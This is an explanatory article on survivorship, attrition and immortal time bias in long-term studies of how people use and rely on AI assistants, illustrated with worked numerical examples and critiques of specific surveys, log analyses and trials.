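# Survivorship and Attrition Bias in Long-Term Studies of Human Reliance on AI Assistants

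## What does a study of AI use over time miss?

A longitudinal study measures the same people more than once over days, months or years. Researchers use such studies to learn how people's use of AI assistants (programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions, write text and carry out tasks on request) changes, and how it affects their work, learning or well-being. A one-off survey cannot show these changes. However, some participants stop using the assistant and some stop answering the researchers, so the results describe only those who remain.

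Many of these studies concern reliance, meaning how far a person uses an assistant's output or leaves work to it. Reliance may be justified, as when a programmer accepts code that works, or excessive, as when the programmer accepts code that doesn't. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised AI models that ran over five consecutive days, tested for excessive reliance after the fifth session. The test measured whether participants would accept the AI's impossible suggestions for new uses of a household item, even though they believed that part of their bonus depended on plausible ones. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, so the test could not measure excessive reliance among the other 108.

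Attrition is this loss of people or observations after a study has begun. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions about everyone who started from only those who remain. If the 108 people who left trusted the AI less than the others did, the finishers' average overstates how readily the original group would accept bad suggestions, and it understates this if they trusted the AI more. Dropout rates did not differ detectably between the study's experimental conditions, which gives some reassurance about comparisons between conditions but does not help in judging the overall level of reliance.

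The usual illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to estimate the vulnerability of aircraft from the damage on those that returned. In the popular version, Wald tells the military to armour the engines because returning planes show few hits there. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for that scene, though a colleague of Wald's later confirmed the reasoning behind it. Wald's wartime memoranda, *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), include an invented example in which 359 of 400 planes return, with 78 hits on the fuselage and 39 on the engines. His method puts the chance of surviving a single hit at 0.95 for the fuselage and 0.61 for the engines. He could not have calculated these figures from the returning planes alone, because undamaged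 engines might mean either that engine hits are fatal or that engines are seldom hit. He also needed to know where bullets land, which in this example is in proportion to the area of each part.

### Five kinds of loss

People who never enrol shape a study's sample in the same way as people who drop out, although this is not strictly attrition because it happens before the study begins. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots that play characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Participants had to have used the platform for over a month, which excluded anyone who tried it and gave up within a few weeks. About half of those who entered had already used it for more than a year. Studies can also miss people with high hopes for AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates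 AI systems, ran an experiment in which software developers did some of their tasks without AI, and a growing number of these enthusiastic developers declined to take part because they did not wish to work that way.

Two further losses are easy to confuse: study dropout, in which a participant stops supplying data, and non-use, in which a person stops using the AI tool. Either can happen without the other. The distinction goes back to work on online health programmes. *The Law of Attrition* (Eysenbach, 2005) called the two processes "dropout attrition" and "nonusage attrition". Of 19,607 people who came across the depression programme MoodGYM on the open internet, 97 completed all five modules, compared with 41 of 182 in a trial of the same programme. Eysenbach attributed the difference partly to research staff contacting the trial participants, which suggests that people in a study may go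 on using a tool for longer than they would if left alone.

Eysenbach also hypothesized that the dropout curve should usually follow the non-use curve, since people who lose interest in a tool will eventually lose interest in questionnaires about it. The Character.AI study fits this poorly. Of its 1,182 initial participants, 439 returned for the second survey, of whom 331 were still using chatbots and 108 had stopped. Most of those who did not return had left Prolific, the website through which Zhang and colleagues had recruited them, so the researchers could not contact them. People who used chatbots more heavily at the start were less likely to answer the second survey, but those who did answer were more likely than lighter users to still be using chatbots. Treating a missing reply as a sign that someone had quit would therefore have reversed the relationship between initial use and quitting.

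A trial can measure dropout and compliance separately if it has some record of use that does not depend on questionnaires. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned 625 people to groups that gave up ChatGPT, the control group for only one day. A browser extension detected messages to ChatGPT, and the researchers also asked about use of other assistants. The final survey reached 85.9% of the treatment group and 74.3% of the control group. Among those who finished, 81.4% of the treatment group kept to their break, against 91.6% of the control group. The treatment group thus had less dropout but lower compliance, which a single figure for "participation" would have hidden.

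Leaving does not always mean that the tool failed. *The Law of Attrition Revisited* (Christensen and Mackinnon, 2006), a reply to Eysenbach, points out that one module of a mental health programme may give visitors all they came for, and borrows the term "e-attainers" for such people. It also notes that dropout and use combine in four ways, including the case of someone who drops out of a study's records while using the programme heavily under new user names. Both points carry over to AI assistants. A student who learns a method from a chatbot and no longer needs to ask about it looks the same in the record as one who found the chatbot useless.

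A study can also lose observations from people who stay in it. In METR's experiment, developers submitted tasks before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. Withheld tasks differ from abandoned tasks, which someone starts but does not finish. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when the draw ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The people remain in the sample in both cases, so a count of participants would not reveal the problem.

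Finally, the assistant itself may change or disappear. Companies retire AI models and change the ones still in use, so a person who has used "the same" assistant for a year may have used several different systems. If a new model replaces the old one halfway through a study, the later measurements mix the effects of experience and the replacement. If the company removes the model without a successor, researchers can no longer observe its use. Zhang and colleagues collected data between September 2024 and May 2026 without access to Character.AI's internal updates, and could not determine whether changes to the platform had affected their participants.

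### Three target quantities

Calling an estimate biased requires a definition of the correct answer. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the now standard definition, building on work by the statistician Donald Rubin. Each person has two potential outcomes, the result they would get with AI (Y₁) and the result they would get without it (Y₀). The effect of AI on that person is the difference, Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because a person writes a given report either with AI or without it. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". For the same reason, a year of improvement among AI users does not by itself show an effect of AI, since they might have improved anyway.

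Researchers can get around this problem by estimating an average effect instead of each individual's. If some people use AI and comparable people do not, the difference between the groups' average results can estimate the average of Y₁ − Y₀ over a population. The choice of population matters a great deal. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) argue that every quantitative study must state its target quantity, meaning exactly what it is meant to estimate, in terms that do not depend on any statistical model.

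For AI assistants, at least three such quantities are of interest:

- The effect on everyone offered the tool counts people who never open it. In a randomised trial this is the intention-to-treat effect. A company deciding whether to buy licences for its whole staff needs this number.
- The effect on everyone who tried the tool leaves out people who never opened it, but keeps those who gave up. It is closer to what an individual wants to know before a first attempt.
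- The effect on continuing users covers only people who are still using the tool at some later date. It bears on the decision whether to take the tool away from them.

All of these are legitimate questions, and their correct answers can differ widely, so it is a mistake to report the answer to one as the answer to another. Eysenbach was careful to specify the population, writing that when many people leave, the usual measures of efficacy understate the effect on those who continue to use an application. *Attrition Revisited*, a later paper on a web-based alcohol trial, states more loosely that non-use leads to an underestimate of an intervention's potential efficacy. That is true if the target is the effect of regular use. For a company buying licences, however, non-use is part of the effect, so a result that includes it is not an underestimate.

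### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people start using an assistant. It raises the output of 600 of them by 10% and lowers the output of the other 400 by 10%. These are true effects, meaning the difference between each person's output with and without AI, which no real study could observe for any one person. The average effect is (600 × 10 − 400 × 10) / 1,000, or +2%.

Six months later, 90% of the people the assistant helped (540) and 40% of those it hindered (160) are still using it and still in the study. The average effect among these 700 people is (540 × 10 − 160 × 10) / 700, or about +5.4%. Neither the assistant nor anyone's skill has improved, so the 3.4-percentage-point increase comes entirely from the higher dropout rate among people the assistant hindered.

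If the retention rates are reversed, 40% of the people whom the assistant helped remain, along with 90% of those it hindered. The survivors' average then falls to −2%, and a tool that helps on average appears to do harm. This is plausible. People who got what they needed may leave, as Christensen and Mackinnon suggested, while others stay because their employer requires the tool.

| Who remains | Helped | Hindered | Total | Average effect among them |
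|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | +2.0% |
| 90% of the helped, 40% of the hindered | 540 | 160 | 700 | +5.4% |
| 40% of the helped, 90% of the hindered | 240 | 360 | 600 | −2.0% |
| 70% of both groups | 420 | 280 | 700 | +2.0% |

In the last row, people leave for reasons unrelated to how the assistant affected them, such as moving house or changing their email address. Those who stay are then a fair cross-section of the whole group, so the ratio of helped to hindered stays at six to four and the average does not shift. The average does become less precise, because with fewer people it depends more on who happens to be included. If the 1,000 starters are themselves a random sample of a larger population, the standard error (the typical chance error) grows from about 0.31 to 0.37 percentage points when 300 of them leave. A weaker condition, called missing at random, requires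 only that dropout be unrelated to the missing outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics.

In any such study, the survivors' average differs from the true average by the covariance between staying and benefiting, divided by the share of people who stay. Covariance measures how far two things rise and fall together. In the second row of the table it is 2.4, and 2.4 / 0.7 gives the error of +3.4 points. In the third row it is −2.4, and −2.4 / 0.6 gives −4 points. When staying and benefiting are unrelated, the covariance and the error are both zero, however many people leave. The retention rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the error. In the second and fourth rows 700 people stay, but only in the second does the survivors' average differ from the average for everyone who started.

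In the same example, the effect also depends on which group is measured. Suppose the company had offered the assistant to 1,250 people, of whom 250 never opened it and saw no change in their output. The effect is then +1.6% for everyone offered the tool, +2% for everyone who tried it, and, with the first set of retention rates, +5.4% for continuing users. A manager who used the last figure to forecast the effect of offering the tool to another 1,250 employees would expect more than three times the actual benefit. The +5.4% figure describes continuing users only because the people missing from the study had also stopped using the assistant; if they had only stopped answering surveys, it would describe survey respondents instead.

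The people a study loses are not always the ones one might expect. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, those who dropped out partway used AI less often, as one might expect. Only 28.7% of them used it daily, against 81.4% of those who finished the questionnaire. Satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly between the two groups, but only 20 of the partial responders had rated it, too few to rule out a real difference. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI and elite skill in competitive programming, analyzed only people with enough recorded activity. The people this filter removed were higher-skilled veterans, many of whom had become less active after ChatGPT appeared but had not left. One might have expected it to remove weak programmers who had given up.

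## Do people abandon tasks and assistants after bad results?

Many analyses rely on the assumption that people an AI assistant serves badly leave more often than those it serves well. Researchers have studied whether people try again or stop after a poor answer within a single task, and whether they return to the assistant over weeks or months. On both time scales, bad results sometimes cause people to leave and sometimes cause them to keep using the assistant.

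### Within a conversation

Message logs don't record whether users got what they wanted, so researchers have to ask them. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) did this with a browser extension in *MonitrLLM*. For two weeks, 26 college students used ChatGPT as they normally would and filled in a short form about any conversation they thought worth reflecting on. They reported what they had wanted and how it had gone, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Their answers were linked to the full transcript. This produced 194 usable conversations. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's notes or rating indicated that they had not reached their goal.

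Students reported failure in 30.0% of the conversations in which they sent at least one follow-up message, compared with 12.0% of those that ended after a single exchange. Failed conversations contained an average of 6.1 student messages, compared with 3.1 in successful ones. In this sample, students tended to write more before leaving when ChatGPT served them badly, so longer conversations were associated with lower satisfaction.

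The comparison does not show that following up causes failure, since hard tasks both need more messages and fail more often. The students also chose what to report. Some who closed ChatGPT after one bad answer may not have filled in the form, in which case single exchanges fail more than 12.0% of the time.

Some students eventually gave up. One stopped after a long coding session because further troubleshooting felt like too much work, and another wrote the code without help. A third grew frustrated and went back to simple tasks that ChatGPT could do well. This last response is especially problematic for a long-term study, because the student's success rate would rise even though the assistant had not changed.

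Transcripts can also hide problems that don't make users quit. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but noted that ChatGPT had been inaccurate about 10% of the time. The student was catching the errors and working around them, and Ojewale and colleagues point out that nothing in the transcript marked the inaccuracy as a problem.

People who leave a conversation may take the task elsewhere. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), an interview study with 16 users of conversational assistants, participants often responded to a bad answer by first rephrasing the request. When that failed, some restarted the conversation and others tried a different company's model. The first company's logs would show an abandoned task even if the second model completed it. Giving up was especially common among the inexperienced participants, who did not know they could give the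 assistant feedback. If that holds more widely, completed tasks come disproportionately from experienced users.

### The effect of a refusal

Conversations that go badly differ from those that go well in many ways besides the assistant's answer. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found a way to isolate the effect of the answer for one kind of bad result, the refusal. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil a nearly identical one in another. If only chance decides which user gets the refusal, then the refusal caused any difference in what the two users do next.

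Kireyev applied this idea to two public collections of conversations with 15 models. Let T be 1 if the model's first reply is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the user then sends another message. The target quantity is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1],

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the user's potential responses with and without a refusal. It is the average effect of refusals on the conversations in which they occurred.

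To estimate it, Kireyev first restricted the data to opening messages with some sign of risk, where most refusals happen. Software then represented each message's content as a list of 1,024 numbers and scored its risk. From these, one set of statistical models predicted the chance of a refusal and another predicted the chance that the user would continue. The final estimate combines the two, so in large samples an error in one set has little effect if the other is right. As a check, Kireyev also compared matched pairs of near-identical messages. In one pair, two people sent the model Vicuna-13b the same request for a gangster's speech. The model refused one of them, who left, and wrote the speech for the other, who continued.

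Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. A simple comparison would often have exaggerated the effect, because people who make risky requests are less likely to continue whatever reply they get. Users of Koala-13b, for example, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted difference was about 3 points and compatible with zero.

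The method depends on the message's content and risk score capturing everything that affects both the refusal and the user's next move. Kireyev notes that this could fail if a model detects signs of an attempt to trick it that the numerical representation misses. The outcome also covers only one further message, so it would miss a user who leaves the conversation after a refusal and returns the next day.

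Users also sometimes keep messaging because they have not got what they wanted, so a further message does not mean that the user is content. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, in a sample chosen to contain many risky requests, the estimated effect of a refusal on whether the user continued was +8.2 points (uncertainty range −5.9 to +22.2). Of the non-empty messages that followed these refusals, 78% repeated or escalated the request.

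These results may differ from the long failed conversations in *MonitrLLM* because the kinds of failure differed. Users can try to correct a wrong answer, but a refusal often leaves them nothing to correct. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies also observed very different people.

### Leaving because the answer sufficed

Search-engine researchers faced a similar problem before AI assistants existed. Someone who searches for tomorrow's weather may read the forecast at the top of the results page and click on nothing. If success is measured by clicks, this counts as an abandoned search, even though the person found what they wanted. Researchers call this good abandonment, as opposed to bad abandonment, where someone gives up because the results are useless.

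The ambiguity is worse with AI assistants because the assistant is supposed to supply the whole answer. Students in the *MonitrLLM* sample reported no failure in 88% of the conversations that ended after one exchange, so most of these early departures look like good abandonment.

Most logs don't include such reports. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked an assistant for help with a purchase. In 49 of them, the user sent no relevant message after the advice. In the other 18, one user rejected the suggested accommodation as too expensive and too far away, and nobody reported buying something or giving up the idea. The study rightly warns against reading this as a purchase rate of zero, since users in the 49 episodes without a relevant follow-up may have bought what the assistant suggested, bought something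 else or lost interest.

Even a measure that works well on average can fail to distinguish the two kinds of leaving. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 250,000 queries to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. One of its tools returns a list of scientific papers with short summaries. The researchers use clicks on papers as their main measure of success, because users who click are more likely to return. But the click rate fell by 24% between users' first and fourth queries, and the researchers think this is because users found what they needed in the summaries. If they are right, their measure of success declines as people get more out of the tool. Direct feedback could show whether they are, but users gave a thumbs up or down on fewer than 2% of the results.

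### How unfinished tasks distort a success rate

Suppose people start 100 tasks with each of two versions of an assistant. With the old version they finish 90, 72 of them correctly. The new version frustrates them more often, and they drop many tasks that are going badly. They finish 60, 54 of them correctly.

| Version | Started | Finished | Right | Success rate among finished tasks | Success rate if every unfinished task counts as a failure |
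|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 90 | 72 | 80% | 72% |
| New | 100 | 60 | 54 | 90% | 54% |

A report that covers only finished tasks shows an improvement of ten percentage points, although people complete 18 fewer tasks correctly. The new version does better on this measure because it leads people to abandon the tasks it handles worst.

Counting every unfinished task as a failure overcorrects if some people stopped because they already had their answer (good abandonment). Depending on how many did, the true success rate is between 72% and 82% for the old version and between 54% and 94% for the new one. The new version is certain to be better only if at least 29 of its 40 unfinished tasks were good abandonment. More data of the same kind would not narrow these ranges, because it would still not include people's reasons for stopping. Asking a random sample of them why they stopped would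 help. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar approach for their tool, which would automatically capture a random share of conversations alongside the ones that users choose to report.

### Returning after a bad first visit

Over longer periods, the clearest sign that bad results drive people away comes from Asta, where 10% of first-time users who ran into an error came back, compared with 53% of those whose first attempt succeeded. Haddad and colleagues call these errors catastrophic, as opposed to merely poor answers.

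A gap this large can hide most early errors from a study of continuing users. Suppose one in ten first-time users meets an error. Of 1,000 newcomers, 100 would meet an error and 10 of those would return, compared with 477 of the other 900. A survey of returning users would then find a first-use error rate of about 2%, a fifth of the true rate.

The comparison is observational, so the error may not explain the whole gap. Errors may be more common with certain requests, such as very long ones, and the people who make those requests may have been less likely to return anyway. But these differences would have to be extreme to account for all 43 points.

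Users were far less likely to leave after a low-quality report than after a crash. Haddad and colleagues had a language model grade the reports from Asta's question-answering tool, and found a return rate of 62.3% after high-quality reports and 54.7% after low-quality ones. If half of all reports were of low quality, they would still make up about 47% of the reports that users returned after, so attrition would barely reduce their share. Users may not have noticed the difference, or a mediocre report may have been good enough for their purposes. The language model's grades may also be a poor guide to what researchers value. Weak answers are still the greater concern for anyone studying excessive reliance, because people who cannot tell that an answer is poor have no reason to leave.

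Kireyev cites research on a banking chatbot in which a single failure to make progress preceded about 45% of long-term abandonments, and three or fewer failures preceded 90%. These figures cover only people who left, so they don't show that one failure is often enough to lose a customer. If a single failure was just as common among customers who stayed, it wouldn't explain why anyone quit. Wald had the opposite problem, since he had damage records only for the aircraft that returned.

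### Do errors keep students using ChatGPT?

*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) appears to show the opposite of the Asta result. The researchers collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates, with 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. They sorted the messages into 42 categories, one of which covered wrong or inconsistent answers from ChatGPT. They then related these categories to how long each student kept using the tool, using a survival model, which analyses the time until an event.

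The model estimates hazard ratios, which compare the rate of leaving at any given time between people who differ in some characteristic. A ratio below 1 means people with more of the characteristic tend to leave later. The ratio for wrong or inconsistent answers was 0.01, which, read literally, means each additional unit of exposure to errors cut the rate of leaving by 99%. Ammari and colleagues interpret this as resilience, saying that students questioned the answers, tested them and stayed involved.

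A simpler explanation is that students who stay longer have more time to encounter errors. Suppose each student gets one wrong answer a week, and these errors don't affect the decision to leave. A student who stays for 5 weeks gets 5 wrong answers, and one who stays for 40 weeks gets 40. A model that predicts length of stay from these totals will show an association between errors and longer use, even though the errors have no effect in this example. Epidemiologists call this general problem immortal time bias. Patients who live longer have more time to receive a treatment, which makes the treatment look as if it prolonged their lives.

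The study is probably open to this objection. Its survival model had 36 observations, one per student, which suggests that it summarised each student's history in a single set of numbers. If those numbers were totals, students who stayed longer would have had more errors simply because they had more of everything. Six other categories, including job applications, multiple-choice questions and code writing, fit this pattern, with ratios between 0.01 and 0.03. Weekly averages would weaken this mechanical link, but it would be better to update each student's count every week and compare only students who are still active at that point.

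The model has two other weaknesses. It used 23 predictors for 36 students, which is far too many for stable estimates. It also did not measure whether students had actually stopped using ChatGPT. As Ammari and colleagues acknowledge, a student's "disengagement" was the last message in the donated history, even if the student went on using ChatGPT the next day. Survival analysis normally censors such students, meaning it records only that they lasted at least until observation ended. This model treated all 36 as having left, so a keen user who had signed up two months before donating counted as someone who quit after two months.

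A second analysis in the same study avoids most of these problems by relating each week's messages to the next week's use. An increase of one standard deviation in wrong or inconsistent answers predicted about 9 fewer interactions the following week, and a similar increase in expressions of frustration predicted about 12 fewer. This is consistent with the expectation that bad results put people off, but it doesn't prove it, because a deadline can produce a week with many messages and many errors, followed by a week in which the student has no work to do.

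Ammari and colleagues found that ChatGPT apologising was the strongest predictor of students using it more the next week. They argue that students value having a mistake acknowledged and corrected, and some of the transcripts support this. But the count of apologies also includes those that weren't followed by a fix. In one 91-turn conversation, ChatGPT apologised in 15 turns without producing working code, and the student gave up on the exchange.

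The study therefore gives little reason to think that errors keep people using an assistant, but it doesn't rule out that established users tolerate errors better than newcomers do. A student who has relied on ChatGPT for months can weigh a wrong answer against past successes, which a first-time Asta user doesn't have.

### Staying without getting faster

If people do not reliably leave after bad results, continued use is weak evidence of good results. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), an earlier METR trial, found that tasks took software developers 19% longer on average when they could use AI. Yet 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, the AI code editor METR had provided for the trial.

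The developers may have kept using AI partly because they misjudged its effect. After the trial, they estimated that it had made their tasks 20% shorter. Becker and colleagues also estimate that AI did speed up some developers, despite the average slowdown. Most of these developers may have been among those who continued, so the 69% figure does not show that any particular developer was wrong to continue. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have been content to finish a little later.

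## Who counts as a user in surveys and usage logs?

People stay with AI assistants or leave them for many reasons, so researchers need to hear from those who left. Many studies exclude these people before the analysis starts. A survey may admit only current users, or an analyst may select accounts with a long record of activity. Such rules usually have a sensible purpose, but they also determine whose experience the results describe.

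### Surveys of current users

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024, and again six months later, about how AI coding assistants had affected their work. The first questionnaire drew 224 responses, and 158 participants were eligible after the study excluded 35 incomplete responses, 16 from people who were not professional engineers and 15 from engineers who weren't using an AI assistant.

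The second invitation went to all 173 engineers who had completed the first questionnaire, including the 15 non-users. Of the 111 responses, 6 were incomplete and 4 came from people who weren't using AI. That left 101 people, 95 of whom had also been eligible the first time. The other six had presumably been among the 15 non-users and had since started using AI. The survey could record the views of people who started using AI between the two rounds, but not of people who stopped, because anyone who reported not using an assistant skipped to the end of the questionnaire.

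In both rounds, 84% of the eligible participants said that AI had improved their productivity. Vella and Blincoe warn that this means "84% of continuing users", not 84% of everyone who tried the tools. The first round gives a rough idea of how much the screening question alone could change the figure. About 133 of the 158 eligible participants reported an improvement, and the question excluded 15 non-users. If all 15 had tried AI and given up without any benefit, the share would be 133 out of 173, or 77%. If none of them had ever tried it, the share would stay at 84%. The larger unknown is how many former users ignored the survey invitation.

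Vella and Blincoe also compared the 95 people who stayed with those who dropped out, and found no significant differences in gender, experience, role, programming language, company size or country. None of these measures opinions of AI, but the published average ratings do. On a scale from 1 to 5, the whole first sample rated AI's effect on feedback at 3.76, on mental effort at 3.75 and on concentration at 3.57. The people who answered both times had given almost the same ratings in the first round (3.73, 3.74 and 3.54), so those who dropped out had not been unhappier with AI at the start.

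They may have become unhappier afterwards. Among those who stayed, the share who thought AI had worsened at least one of these three things rose from 14% to 27%, but nobody moved to a negative view of AI's effect on their productivity. An engineer who came to that view and stopped using AI would not have qualified for the second round.

Medical researchers use the term "prevalent users" for people who are already taking a treatment when a study begins. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, describe how including such people distorted research on hormone therapy. A study that compared women already on the therapy with women who weren't suggested that it lowered the risk of coronary heart disease, but a later randomised trial found that it raised the risk. Other researchers reanalysed the original data, comparing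 women who were just starting the therapy with women who weren't, and also found a higher risk. Women who had developed heart disease or reacted badly to the therapy were less likely to be among its current users, so the first comparison missed much of the harm.

Surveys of AI users are open to the same error, and some exclude people who use AI infrequently. In a survey launched in April 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, 86% of respondents reported gains in speed. The analysis linked answers to usage between mid-May and early June and left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in that time. This rule was meant to reduce random error in the usage measures, but it also removed anyone who had answered in April and stopped using the assistant by mid-May. Anthropic acknowledges that the respondents are not representative and that it filtered out infrequent users. *Bowling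 with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated chat histories, had a stricter minimum of 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

### Groups defined by later activity

Logs cover people who ignore questionnaires, but researchers still have to choose whose logs to analyse. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, used two years of records from JetBrains programming software. They included only devices that were active in both October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, and October 2024. They drew two groups of 400 from these devices. The "AI users" had used JetBrains' built-in assistant at least once in every month from April to October 2024, and the "non-users" had never used it.

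The study compares committed users with people who never started using the assistant. It excludes people who tried it and quit, such as a programmer who started in January 2024 and gave up in March. It also excludes a programmer who used it every working day but took August off.

From October 2022 to September 2024, the number of characters typed per device rose by an average of 587 a month among AI users and 75 among non-users. Part of this gap may come from immortal time bias, because the researchers defined the groups by what the devices did later. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, explain this bias with the question of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. A scientist has to live from the discovery until the award to count as a winner, while a colleague who dies a year after a similar discovery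 counts as a non-winner. The same bias may have affected the study of students' ChatGPT histories.

Immortal time can distort results substantially. Hansford and colleagues cite a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which an analysis with immortal time produced a hazard ratio of 0.56, which looks like a large benefit. When the researchers structured the same comparison like a trial, the ratio was 1.12, which is compatible with no effect.

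In the JetBrains study, the rule guaranteed that AI users had the software open in each of the last six months of the trend. Non-users only had to be active in the first month and in October 2024, after the trend ended, so they could be idle in any of those six months. The researchers counted inactivity as zero, so idle months could lower the non-users' average at the end of the period but not the AI users'. This is an inference from the published design, and Sergeyuk and colleagues did not test for it.

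The rule could steepen the AI group's trend even if AI changed nothing. If every programmer typed 10,000 characters in a working month and was idle one month in five, the average would be 8,000 characters in an ordinary month. In the last six months it would be 10,000 for AI users, because the rule removes anyone with an idle month in that period. A straight line fitted to the 24 months would rise by about 74 characters a month for AI users and fall by about 20 for non-users. The non-users' line falls because every device also had to be active in the first month. The selection rule alone would therefore create a gap of about 94 characters a month between the two trends.

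The real gap was 512. For this effect to explain the whole gap, programmers would have to type about 54,500 characters in a working month and still be idle one month in five. Its true contribution depends on how often the devices fell idle and could be much smaller. Even without idle months, the rule could favour programmers whose workload was growing, since people with more work in mid-2024 had more occasions to use the assistant.

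Sergeyuk and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the difference. They call the division into users and non-users descriptive, and point out that busier programmers may have been more likely to adopt the assistant. They acknowledge that some "non-users" may have used other AI tools. This could be common, because in their accompanying survey of 62 programmers, 42 used ChatGPT and 29 GitHub Copilot, but only 23 used the JetBrains assistant.

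A better comparison would begin follow-up when someone first uses the assistant on a device. Researchers could match that device with a similar one on which nobody had used the assistant by that date, then follow both, even if the new user stops. Yang and colleagues caution that cutting the guaranteed period out of the analysis is not enough, because people who lasted long enough to qualify still differ from those who didn't.

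The JetBrains survey was better than the logs at finding people who had quit. It screened out only those who had not used AI for coding, so former users could take part, and two of the five interviewees had stopped using it. One said that trying to write the right prompt wasted a lot of time. But the researchers invited 1,231 people and got only 62 usable responses, so the survey cannot show how common such experiences are.

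Selection can also make usage appear to fall. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers classed people as "power users" once they ranked among a day's top 1,000 senders of voice messages, and followed them from then on. The paper notes that this may bias the results. Many will have qualified on an unusually busy day, so their use would tend to drop afterward even if their habits had not changed.

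### What "retained" means

Retention figures depend on what counts as activity. For example, of 100 people who start using an assistant in January, 30 might use it every month, 20 might skip February or March but use it in April, 15 might miss April but return in May, and 35 might leave for good before April. April retention would be 30% if users had to be active every month, 50% if they only had to be active in April, and 65% if those who returned in May also counted.

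| Definition of retention in April | Share retained |
|---|---|
| Active in every month from February to April | 30% |
| Active in April | 50% |
| Active in April or any later month | 65% |

All three are defensible. The first resembles the JetBrains rule and counts anyone who takes a break as lost. The last requires later data, so the April figure can rise as people come back.

Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, used the middle definition. They studied Scout, an AI tool for searching patient records at Duke University's hospitals. Of the people they could observe for long enough, 59.8% used it in the first month after the month they started, 47.5% in the third and 45.9% in the sixth. Yeh and colleagues note that the later estimates come from fewer cohorts and do not follow a fixed population, so the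 figures do not show a single group shrinking and then settling. The first figure covers 753 people and the last only 342, because many had started too recently to have a sixth month.

These retention figures exclude the largest cohort. Scout became widely available in July 2026, and 1,722 of its 2,635 users started that month. The data ended in early August, before those users had a complete following month. The retention rates cover only earlier users, many of whom had volunteered for a trial or heard about the tool from colleagues, so the rates may not predict how long the July cohort will stay.

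The measured rate of use also depends on the starting group. Yeh and colleagues report that 77.9% of the practitioners who completed the required training (2,080 of 2,671) went on to use Scout. But the hospitals had made 8,306 accounts eligible, so only 25% of those offered the tool had both completed the training and used it by early August.

Even the number of users can be uncertain. A second export from the Scout system contained 2,534 users instead of 2,635, and 96 of the 101 missing people had started before the July launch. Yeh and colleagues say that the earliest ways of getting access were recorded least systematically. Any estimate of long-term use has to rely on these early users because they have the longest histories.

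According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. The meaning of this figure depends on how the calculation treats people who left. Suppose 100 people each send 10 messages a day, and six months later 60 remain, sending 15 each. Average use has risen by 50% among those who remain, but it has fallen by 10% if the 40 who left are counted as sending zero. OpenAI's sample covered accounts created from mid-October 2025, with activity up to the end of May 2026, so only people who joined before December could have reached six months.

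### What usage logs leave out

Company logs usually follow accounts, and people move between accounts and products. OpenAI regularly publishes ChatGPT data that cover only individual plans. An employee whose company buys ChatGPT may switch to a work account and disappear from these data even while using ChatGPT more. In Vella and Blincoe's survey, 82% of the matched engineers changed their combination of AI tools within six months, and the average number of tools per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9. The maker of any one tool might count many of these people as lost or declining users.

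Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied OpenAI's data on ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies manage centrally, and could not see employees' personal accounts. They record a zero when a company has access but nobody uses it in a given week, but a company that closes its workspace leaves the data altogether. Their analysis of which workers use ChatGPT covers 1,764 organisations that were still active six months after adopting it, and their analysis of what workers use it for covers 973 of these. Neither analysis can show whether companies that stopped using ChatGPT had used it differently.

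The growth figures for ChatGPT Enterprise are less vulnerable to survivorship bias. Among companies that had adopted it by June 2025, the total amount of text it generated rose nearly fourfold by March 2026. If customers who leave are still counted in the cohort, their departure lowers the total, whereas an average across the remaining customers may rise.

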